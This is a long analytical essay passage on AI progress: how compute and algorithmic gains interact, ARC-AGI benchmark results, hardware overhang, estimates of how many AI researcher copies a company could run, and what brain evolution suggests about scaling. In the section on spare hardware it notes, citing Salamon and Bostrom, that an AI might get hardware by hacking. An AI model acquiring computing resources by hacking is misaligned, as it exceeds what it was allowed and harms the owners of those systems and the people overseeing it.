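| 1,000,000 | 26 | 18 | about 54 million | 54-fold |

A researcher who tried the new method with one unit of compute would see no benefit, but a company with a million units would cut its costs by more than 98 per cent.

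The transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at many sizes, the avoidable part of the error fell faster in transformers. On their fitted curves, a thousandfold increase in compute cuts this error by 47 per cent in a transformer and 37 per cent in an LSTM. A transformer needs about a seventh as much compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations. If the curves continue, it needs about a fiftieth as much at 10¹⁹ operations and about a 340th at 10²². Four refinements to the transformer after 2017 hardly changed how quickly the error fell as compute increased, so they should reduce the compute needed by about the same modest proportion at every size.

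A second invention that matters more at large scale is a better way to divide compute between a bigger network and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into size. With a thousand times the compute, a developer who followed their formula would train a network about 155 times as large on six or seven times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla team concluded that size and text should grow equally, about 32-fold each in this example. The earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs, but at the scale of 2023, correcting it cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

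Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total saving in computation of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly twelve doublings. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction contributed more than ten of those doublings. But in a training run of only 10¹⁶ operations, all the inventions of the period might save a factor of 20, which is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

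These totals are extrapolated from LSTM runs that used at most about 10¹⁷ operations to the budgets of 2023, which were more than 100,000 times larger. If the difference between the two slopes is 25 per cent smaller than measured, the total saving falls from 3,360 to 485, and if it is 25 per cent larger, the total rises to almost 36,000. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent years learning how to scale them, as they have with transformers. The two large inventions still account for most of the saving across this range, so that finding is more certain than the total.

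### Why the split breaks down

The table shows why nobody can divide progress cleanly between compute and methods if the saving depends on scale. Suppose a developer goes from the old method with one unit of compute to the new method with 1,000, and the error falls from 100 to 42. If we add the compute first, it lowers the error to 51, and the new method then lowers it to 42. If we change the method first, the error stays at 100, and compute accounts for the whole reduction. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 9 points of the reduction require both the new method and the extra compute.

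If developers then go from 1,000 units to a million without any new ideas, the saving over the old method grows from 7-fold to 54-fold. Someone who measured progress against the old method would report a sevenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes makes the same criticism of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters, using a series of ever larger transformers that use only some parts of the network for each word. The methods in this series appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

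Scale also affects which discoveries people can make. A method that looks useless in a small experiment may work best in a large training run. The reverse also happens. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". This dependence on scale supports Moravec's view that computing power sets the pace of research. It also means that estimates of r, the returns to research effort, may be too high if they count gains from larger training runs as the result of research.

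### The part played by data

Some of the apparent progress in methods came from better training data. Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025 and up to 10¹⁹ operations. On a set of ten fairly easy tests, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The earliest collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The latest draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a program to select the text most likely to improve a model.

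Gundlach and colleagues could not have detected most of this, because they measured prediction error on one fixed body of text. But Patel and Han's result may not hold for the largest models. They point out that a small network has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives a rough breakdown of the fall in the cost of training a model to match GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's small public project nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about a 600th of the price. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software tuned to the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. He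 did not check these factors in detail, but they show how several moderate improvements can combine to produce a large fall in cost.

Better data does not fit easily under either compute or ideas. Choosing text well is a method, but paying experts to write it is buying knowledge, which is closer to Hanson's picture of AI progress than to Sutton's. Data can also depend on compute used to train another model. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Most estimates would count this as a large gain in efficiency, even though the larger model had to be trained first.

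### Is an idea still missing?

Critics of scaling can accept this account of how past models improved and still maintain that the next step needs an idea nobody has had yet. LeCun holds that systems that learn mainly by predicting text lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that would let them foresee the results of their actions and plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training data but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones. He would combine the networks with explicit symbols and rules.

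If they are right, larger language models should do badly on tasks where they have to work out unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, designs tests of this kind. Each puzzle in its ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it without training. The best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition, which strictly limited compute, solved 24 per cent.

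In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". Eleven months later, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8. These companies did not face the competition's limits on compute, so the rise from 24 per cent cannot be credited to better methods alone. But AI systems can now solve most of these puzzles, so the puzzles are no longer evidence that a new idea is missing.

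ARC-AGI-3 is harder. Its simple turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Scores depend strongly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed.

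The like-for-like comparison uses the Standard figures. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent on the official harness in July 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's general table shows scores of 97 to 100 per cent for several models released later in the autumn, but it does not name the harness. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95 per cent, matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores are not comparable with the 62.7 per cent.

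Comparing the two harnesses also shows unusually clearly what a method can contribute, because the model stays the same. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,098 with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent for $17,332 with the Provider Adapter. Better handling of memory raised the score by more than half and cut the cost by a third. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol.

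The gain from extra compute also depended on the harness. With the Standard harness, going from low to maximum reasoning raised Astra's score from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. With the Provider Adapter, the score rose only from 98.0 to 98.6 per cent, though it had little room to rise.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI to need many more moves than people to learn a game. Astra also kept notes in its own shorthand, recording objects, positions, rules and planned moves, and ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models. They are very close to what LeCun and Marcus said was missing, and Astra produced them without being given the notation. Marcus could answer that the system succeeds because it uses explicit symbols, as he recommended. If so, training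 can produce the symbols, and designers do not need to build them in.

LeCun's argument holds up better, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which makes them a poor test of whether a system can predict what happens in a kitchen or on a building site. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Measuring Astra's efficiency by its moves also leaves out everything that went into training it, which matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence. Even the cheaper kind of run was expensive. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, so the $18,817 it spent on Astra's best run would have paid for almost 1,500 human attempts.

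The scores do not show whether scale or new ideas closed the gap. They come without figures for training compute, and developers have changed their methods at the same time, for example by using more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Perhaps developers did find the new ideas that ARC Prize called for within the year. But anyone can say that after the fact, so a claim that something is missing is worth testing only if the person making it says in advance what is missing, as LeCun and Marcus did.

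## What spare hardware would buy once a human-level design exists

If researchers find the design for human-level AI late, plenty of computers that can run it may already exist, which is the situation AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes. People could run the new software on many of these machines, so many powerful systems would probably exist soon after the first. If the software is ready before the hardware is cheap, the first system will be very expensive and such systems will stay rare.

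*Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers define the term in several conflicting ways, and suggests that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. The definition matters because a company might have plenty of chips to run a finished AI but too few to train a much bigger one.

### If the hardware comes last, or the design does

Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on whether the hardware or the human-level design arrives last. Sandberg summarised their talk on the subject in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

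Suppose researchers have a good design before they have a computer that can run it. They will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest computer they can afford is just big enough, and that one AI will take up the whole computer. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget will run two copies after two years and 32 after ten. At first the AI adds only one researcher to the workforce, which then grows no faster than the supply of hardware.

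Suppose computers become powerful enough to run a human-level AI before anyone knows how to program one, and the price of computing keeps halving every two years. If someone finds the design twenty years later, the budget that would have run one copy at the start will run 1,024 on the first day. The owners could instead run fewer copies that are larger or faster. Either way, any feedback from AI to AI research starts with the equivalent of a thousand researchers instead of one.

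Shulman and Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early explosion that starts gradually, and pessimists a late, sudden one. They thought it hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth. They worried more about the sudden kind, because most societies would be unprepared for a breakthrough after decades of disappointment, and whoever made it would have strong reasons to cut corners on safety. Sandberg considered slowing Moore's law to keep the overhang small, but doubted that anyone would want to. He also considered speeding up brain emulation, but emulation could produce its own overhang if computers became powerful enough long before neuroscientists knew what to simulate.

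A third possibility is that the first design needs a supercomputer, even though ordinary computers are plentiful. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) thought that a massive effort might produce hundreds of these supercomputers, but probably not a million within a couple of years. He imagined the first AI taking five years to double its intelligence if it depended on unusual, expensive hardware, and two months if it ran on ordinary computers.

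### The hardware left over from training

Machine learning weakens the distinction between the two cases. Shulman and Sandberg compared the available hardware with what it takes to *run* one mind, but a neural network's developer first needs enough to *train* it, which takes far more. Once training ends, the same chips can run copies. So even if hardware arrives last, the developer may have a large workforce immediately.

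A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training on a token takes roughly three times as many operations as generating one. If a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could in principle generate 90 trillion in the next 100 days, though chips work less efficiently when generating text. A toy calculation in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* gives 40 million forward passes (runs through the network, each normally producing one token) per second from the training chips alone. But the first systems to match human researchers might need many passes to do what a person does quickly. If they needed a thousand for each step of a person's work, the chips could do 40,000 steps a second.

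### What the owners could enlarge

The easiest way to use spare hardware is to run more copies of the AI. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, expected the population of digital minds to grow until it filled the available hardware. Their owners would keep buying computing time until one more copy earned less than it cost to run, and an AI might also get hardware by hacking. The supply of chips limits how many copies can run, and extra copies are only worth running if there are separate tasks for them to do.

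Making each copy think faster is harder than running more copies. Salamon and Bostrom suggested that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run AI at far more than human speed by the time the software is ready. But a hundred chips are not the same as one chip a hundred times as fast, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. Engineers can divide the arithmetic for a single token among several chips, but the chips then have to exchange results, and beyond some point the exchange takes more time than dividing the work saves. Since the mid-2000s, computers have improved mostly by doing more operations in parallel, so an overhang built up in this way would increase the number of copies much more than the speed of each one.

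Copies could also share what they know. A new copy starts with everything the original learned in training, and Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists skill transfer among the advantages digital minds would have in working together. If millions of copies learned from their work and pooled the results, they could pick up missing skills much faster than people do. Today's models can do this only clumsily. Their internal numbers stay fixed while they run, so one copy's discovery reaches the others through notes, which take up part of the limited text a model can consider at once, or through further training, which takes time and can damage other abilities.

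Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, points out that the biases of today's AI copies are also highly correlated, so copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell (2026) writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects developers to be able to fix this eventually, because neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, and developers could make a team of AIs more varied than a human team.

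Spare hardware could also be used to train a larger version of the design. This is slow, since the largest training runs can take three months or more, according to GovAI. Developers can avoid some of the delay by giving an existing model repeated rounds of shorter training. Training a larger version also requires data, and the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers can instead train on problems with checkable answers, but in fields such as biology, training may have to wait for experiments. A larger model also takes more computation to run. If it has ten times as many adjustable numbers, and uses all of them for every token, the same chips will run about a tenth as many copies.

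### Longer thinking

The owners could also let each copy spend longer on a problem, either making many separate attempts or reasoning at greater length in one.

Many attempts help when someone can recognise a right answer. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try, and a program can check its answers. A hundred tries give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99 per cent. Without a reliable check, the few right answers are mixed in with hundreds of wrong ones. More attempts are useless if the system has no chance of solving the problem. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* notes that current systems fail at many tasks that people can do, however much compute they use for inference.

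Longer reasoning lets later steps build on earlier ones, whereas separate attempts can't build on each other. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems are inherently serial, meaning that no amount of parallel computation can replace a long sequence of steps. One of its examples is a cellular automaton, which in its simplest form is a row of cells that is updated repeatedly, with each cell's next state depending on its own state and those of its neighbours. Under some rules, nobody knows how to find the thousandth row without working through the rows before it. Extra computers can divide up the cells within a row, but they can't begin row 1,000 before row 999 exists. A model therefore can't replace a longer chain of reasoning with many short attempts on a problem like this.

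How much a model gains from longer reasoning depends partly on its harness, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Longer reasoning also takes compute away from other uses. If a model reasons a hundred times as long about each problem, the same compute covers only a hundredth as many. The answer also arrives later. At 50 tokens a second, a chain of five million tokens takes almost 28 hours, however many other chips are free.

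### Twenty million researchers

GovAI's supplement estimates how large a research workforce one company could run if it had a system as good as an expert AI researcher. The calculation divides the tokens a company can generate in a day by the tokens needed for one researcher's day of work. OpenAI has enough hardware for inference to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. For the second number, GovAI used a test on which AI systems attempted AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours and produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens. So

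10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or about 20 million researcher-equivalents. Because a day's work might take ten times fewer or ten times more tokens, GovAI gives a range from 2 × 10⁶ to 2 × 10⁸. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

About 2.3 million copies could do the work of these 20 million researchers. Each copy, generating 50 tokens a second around the clock, would produce 4.3 million tokens a day, enough for more than eight and a half researcher-days. The estimate is based on using all of the company's inference hardware for research, which would leave none for its customers.

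The number of tokens per day of work is the weakest part. It measures how much text the systems produced in the time allowed, whether or not they did as well as a person. If a system wrote half a million tokens and failed, that doesn't show that half a million tokens are enough for a day's research.

GovAI took its method from Denain, Ho and Sevilla, who published an estimate for Epoch AI in October 2025. They estimated that there were 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, counting only work on tasks that AI could already do. To estimate the supply of tokens, they assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips for running its models. That would be enough for GPT-5 to produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Estimates of how many messages ChatGPT sends suggested about 20 trillion, and they settled on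 a median of 19 trillion.

They then converted tokens into workers in two ways. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the output of 80 million workers. But a token of human thought may not be equivalent to a token from GPT-5. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gives the median of 7 million.

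GovAI borrowed the method, so the similarity of the two results is not independent confirmation. A comparison with the brain gives a much lower number. Denain, Ho and Sevilla put OpenAI's inference hardware at 10²⁵ operations a day. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Carlsmith estimated for the brain, this hardware could run a little over 100,000 minds. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as about 350,000 people working eight-hour days, which is just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. That would still be many times the research staff of any AI company.

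### What an expert would cost to run

GovAI's estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. They could cost far more, because they might be larger or have to think for much longer. The table shows how the estimate changes if a day of expert work costs more than GovAI assumed.

| Cost of a researcher-day compared with GovAI's assumption | Central estimate of the workforce | Range |
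|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million |
| 10 times | 2 million | 200,000 to 20 million |
| 100 times | 200,000 | 20,000 to 2 million |
| 1,000 times | 20,000 | 2,000 to 200,000 |

If the design took a thousand times as much computing power to run, the low end of the range would be no larger than the staff a leading company might already have, and the spare hardware would add little.

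Current prices don't settle how likely this is. Epoch AI says GPT-5 could do a debugging job for $1 to $10 that a company might pay a software engineer $50 to $100 to do, but that job was well within GPT-5's abilities. Costs are sometimes much higher for tasks that systems can barely do, as with the ARC-AGI-3 run that cost as much as almost 1,500 human attempts.

A high price might not last long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in running costs would disappear in less than two years. But part of the fall came from cheaper hardware, and developers may not be able to shrink an expert-level system as easily as they shrank earlier ones. The stock of hardware is also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is increasing fourfold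 a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. So if the first expert-level system is very expensive, it will probably cause a delay of a few years, during which a company has only a small number of AI researchers, much as in Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case.

### Many ordinary researchers or one excellent one

Twenty million researcher-equivalents require a system that can do a researcher's job. Human-level AI, as defined here, needs only the ability of an average person, and most people could not do frontier AI research. Loosemore similarly distinguished an AI that could be a general household servant from one that could work in an AI laboratory, and thought only the laboratory worker could set off an intelligence explosion. If the first human-level design is merely average, its owners could have an enormous workforce that cannot help improve it. They would do better to use their spare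 hardware for a larger version or for longer thinking.

GovAI concedes that an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. Much depends on whether they could recognise a great idea. If each of a million researchers has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting on the idea in a given year, somebody will probably do so within a few years, and a small experiment might show that it works. But if testing an idea takes a large training run, the laboratory can try only a few, and mediocre researchers lack the skill to choose them well.

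This objection also gives a reason to expect faster progress later. If one excellent researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, a modest improvement in the system could be worth more than a tenfold increase in copies. GovAI therefore lists it as one reason its model may understate the feedback from better AI.

### Work that has to be done in sequence

Sandberg thought AI software progressed slowly because it depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must finish before they can plan the next ones. He thought 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. This is a problem for the sudden intelligence explosion he and Shulman described. If the human-level design came late because extra researchers did little to speed up the search, then thousands of AI copies might also do little to speed up the search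 for a better design.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how severe the limit can be. If a share *s* of a job must be done in sequence and *n* workers can divide up the rest perfectly, the job goes

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast as with one worker. Suppose *s* is 5 per cent. A thousand workers make the job 19.6 times as fast, and 20 million make it just under 20 times as fast. A laboratory that already had a thousand researchers would finish this job hardly any sooner with 20 million. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people who work with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the part that extra help cannot speed up. It also cites a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which is that people with more computers usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Twenty million researchers could pursue thousands of projects at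 once even if no single project finished much earlier.

Running AI researchers faster would help with work that can't be sped up by adding more of them. If each insight has to build on the last, a thousand AI researchers thinking at ten times human speed could do in one year the thinking that would take Sandberg's 1,000 people ten years. They would still have to wait for experiments. Loosemore compared this to pregnancy, which nine women cannot complete in one month, but he argued that a more intelligent experimenter might avoid some of the waiting. For example, instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AI might get the same information from a set of quick, very small experiments.

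Trammell thinks the usual growth models of automated research leave out a limit of this kind. The models allow for diminishing returns, but in them each doubling of the number of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. He adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once with the tools available. Suppose the speed of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, and a laboratory goes from 2,000 to 20 million. Without a ceiling, this 10,000-fold increase makes progress 100 times as fast. If only 200,000 can find useful, separate work, progress is only ten times as fast, because the other 19.8 million add nothing.

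Part of the ceiling comes from coordination. Researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine them. A team of 1,000 has about half a million pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 20 million has about 200 trillion. AI researchers should coordinate more easily than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's code and experimental records without years of education. Trammell therefore expects the ceiling to jump when AI takes over the research, but not to disappear.

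What happens afterwards depends on how fast better tools raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the effective number of researchers, it has no effect and the usual models hold. If it rises more slowly than that but still faster than the technology improves, an explosion happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back progress more than a lack of ways to organise them, but that this may change if automation makes the number of researchers grow extremely quickly.

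Hardly anyone has tried to measure this ceiling. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model with less compute, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time. The ceiling for that problem would be the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Running the test again with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling can rise.

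## What brains suggest about size and intelligence

A company could use spare hardware to train a larger version of its human-level design. A scaling law would predict how far the error would fall, but not what the larger system could do. Animal brains offer a different kind of evidence. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. The human brain is now three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with much the same layout, and humans have built cities and computers. If moderately enlarging an ape's brain made that difference, enlarging it further might bring another gain in ability.

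There is good evidence that the human brain resembles an enlarged ape brain, but it is much less certain that its size explains what people can do.

### Counting neurons

Brain weight is a poor guide to ability, since elephants and whales have heavier brains than people. Researchers long preferred the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for its body size. Humans score 7 or 8, far more than any other species. But the African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a camel, and capuchin monkeys score higher than the great apes, although apes behave more flexibly.

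The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead. Her method, the isotropic fractionator, turns brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei. Researchers stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, count them in small samples and scale the count up to the whole brain. The usual figure for humans is 86 billion neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

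Among primates, brain weight rises roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain weighs what a primate brain with that many neurons should weigh, and that the cortex holds a typical share of them for a primate. The human brain is exceptional only in its total number of neurons. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, its extra size comes mainly from the fast growth of the foetal brain continuing into early infancy, which required changes in the activity of only a few regulators.

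These counts are less exact than they look. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that nobody can properly justify the figure of 86 billion and that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Even the low estimate of 61 billion for the whole brain is about twice the estimate for a chimpanzee. But a count doesn't show how the neurons connect, and some parts of the human brain grew more than others. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees, though these figures come from the early anatomist Korbinian Brodmann.

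The elephant is a hard case for the view that more neurons mean more intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) examined the brain of one adult male African elephant.

| | African elephant | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 257 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion |

The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has only a third as many neurons. The elephant's cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, contains 97.5 per cent of the brain's neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that these neurons may process signals from the trunk or from the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate.

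Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues conclude that intelligence goes with the number of neurons in the *cortex*. This fits the data, but she had earlier proposed the number in the cortex and cerebellum combined, and the elephant has three times as many of those as people do. She narrowed the hypothesis after this result contradicted it, and one elephant is little evidence for the narrower version. The comparison also depends on ranking species by intelligence, which *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* warns against. Still, the elephant shows that extra neurons do not automatically add general ability. It matters where they are and what they do, so an AI developer who enlarges the wrong part of a system might gain little.

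### Brain size among people

Comparisons between people avoid some of these problems, because all human brains have nearly the same design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) puts the correlation between brain size and measured IQ at about 0.3. Larger datasets give lower figures. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.24 in a 2015 meta-analysis of 88 studies. Gideon Nave and colleagues found 0.19 in 2019, using brain scans and reasoning tests from about 13,600 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

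A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation (about a tenth) larger than average would score 3.6 IQ points higher on average. If the relationship were causal and stayed linear, doubling brain volume, an increase of about ten standard deviations, would add 36 points, enough to take an average person into the top 1 per cent. But the relationship may not be causal, since good nutrition or fewer childhood infections could produce both a larger brain and a higher score. Nor can we test whether it stays linear up to double the average volume, because no human brain is that large.

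Yudkowsky points to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was far more productive than the average person but did not seem to have a brain even twice as large. This suggests that something other than brain size can greatly affect what a mind achieves. Some people have brains 25 per cent larger than average without being superintelligent, so that much extra size can't be enough for superintelligence.

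### Limits that apply to brains

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, as *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* notes. Doubling the brain's size would therefore raise a person's food needs by roughly a fifth. People today could easily eat that much more, but gorillas already spend about eight hours a day eating, which limits how much more energy they could get for a larger brain. Human ancestors may have escaped this limit by cooking, because cooked food yields more calories.

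Birth is another possible limit, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. Yudkowsky doubts that people are at this limit, since some have larger heads than average and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He infers that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. This is some evidence against continued gains from size, but evolution selects for surviving children, and highly intelligent people such as von Neumann, who had one child, do not always have more of them.

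*Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* describes how larger brains also need different wiring. Signals take longer to cross a larger brain. At 10 metres a second, a reasonable speed for a thin nerve fibre, a signal needs 15 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. Light in an optical cable crosses a 300-metre data centre in about 1.5 microseconds, a ten-thousandth of the time. Neurons are also far slower than digital components. They can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred successive steps.

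Machines aren't limited by the width of a birth canal or the food they can gather, and their owners can add hardware to an existing system. The owners do have to pay for electricity, and chips that work together have to wait for one another's results. But these limits have no particular connection to the size of a human brain, so there is no reason to expect them to stop machines at the human level.

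### Individual ability or culture

People may have overtaken chimpanzees more through learning from one another than through greater individual ability. No one could work out how to build a computer from nothing on their own. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe a dispute about what explains cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it inherits. "Individual cognition" accounts hold that people accumulate more complex cultures mainly because evolution made each person more intelligent. Rival accounts attribute this mainly to skills for learning from others.

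The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends a cultural account, citing European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers had equally large brains but lacked knowledge that the locals had built up over many generations, such as how to make a poisonous plant safe to eat.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about space, quantities and causes, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or understanding a gesture, the children were right about twice as often as either kind of ape. The children's brains were more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's, so if size directly improved all kinds of thinking, they should have done better on both sets of tasks. But the experimenters were human, which may have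 helped the children on the social tasks, and toddlers' results may not apply to adults. Whiten (2020) thinks that researchers have neglected non-social thinking as a cause of human technology.

A small improvement in copying accuracy could have made skills last much longer. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, it takes an average of 1/(1 − *p*) attempts for somebody to get it wrong. That is 10 attempts at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, uses this reasoning to suggest that culture might become useful quite abruptly once a species passes a certain level of ability.

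If culture explains most of the difference, brain size is weaker evidence that enlarging an AI system will take it far beyond people. Language models already learn from a great deal of human culture, so they have had much of the benefit of culture before reaching the human level. Pope rejects the analogy between human evolution and a sudden jump in AI ability in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, because only its genes passed to the next generation. Culture removed that bottleneck, and human abilities then grew much faster than evolution could have improved them. AI developers already keep their data, code and trained models from one generation to the next, so they have no comparable bottleneck to remove.

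The history of machine learning also makes it doubtful that a threefold enlargement is enough by itself. A network with three times as many parameters, trained on three times as much text, needs about nine times the compute. Training compute grew ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2023, which would have been enough for about seven such enlargements. The systems improved greatly over that period, partly because of new methods, but no single step looked like the change from chimpanzees to people.

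In response to the cultural explanation, Yudkowsky says he thinks chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. Culture and individual ability each make the other more valuable, so the credit can't be divided neatly between them, any more than AI progress can be divided between compute and methods. He also doubts that people have exhausted the gains from sharing knowledge, since copies of an AI system might exchange complete skills, and people could be 1 per cent of the way past the threshold instead of 99 per cent.

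But he acknowledges that the first 1 per cent might be worth more than all the rest. A group that can pass on some of its discoveries may have a huge advantage over one that can pass on none, while perfect sharing might add much less. His counterexample is the printing press, which improved on writing and was followed by the Industrial Revolution. The case is suggestive, but printing was only one of many changes in those centuries.

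### What hominid evolution can show

Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between ape and human intelligence to better "algorithms", meaning the way the brain processes information. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so he thinks evolution would have needed much less time if size had been the only obstacle. In his view, the fossils still rule out the idea that each further gain in intelligence needs a vastly larger brain, because a fourfold increase was enough, together with whatever else improved.

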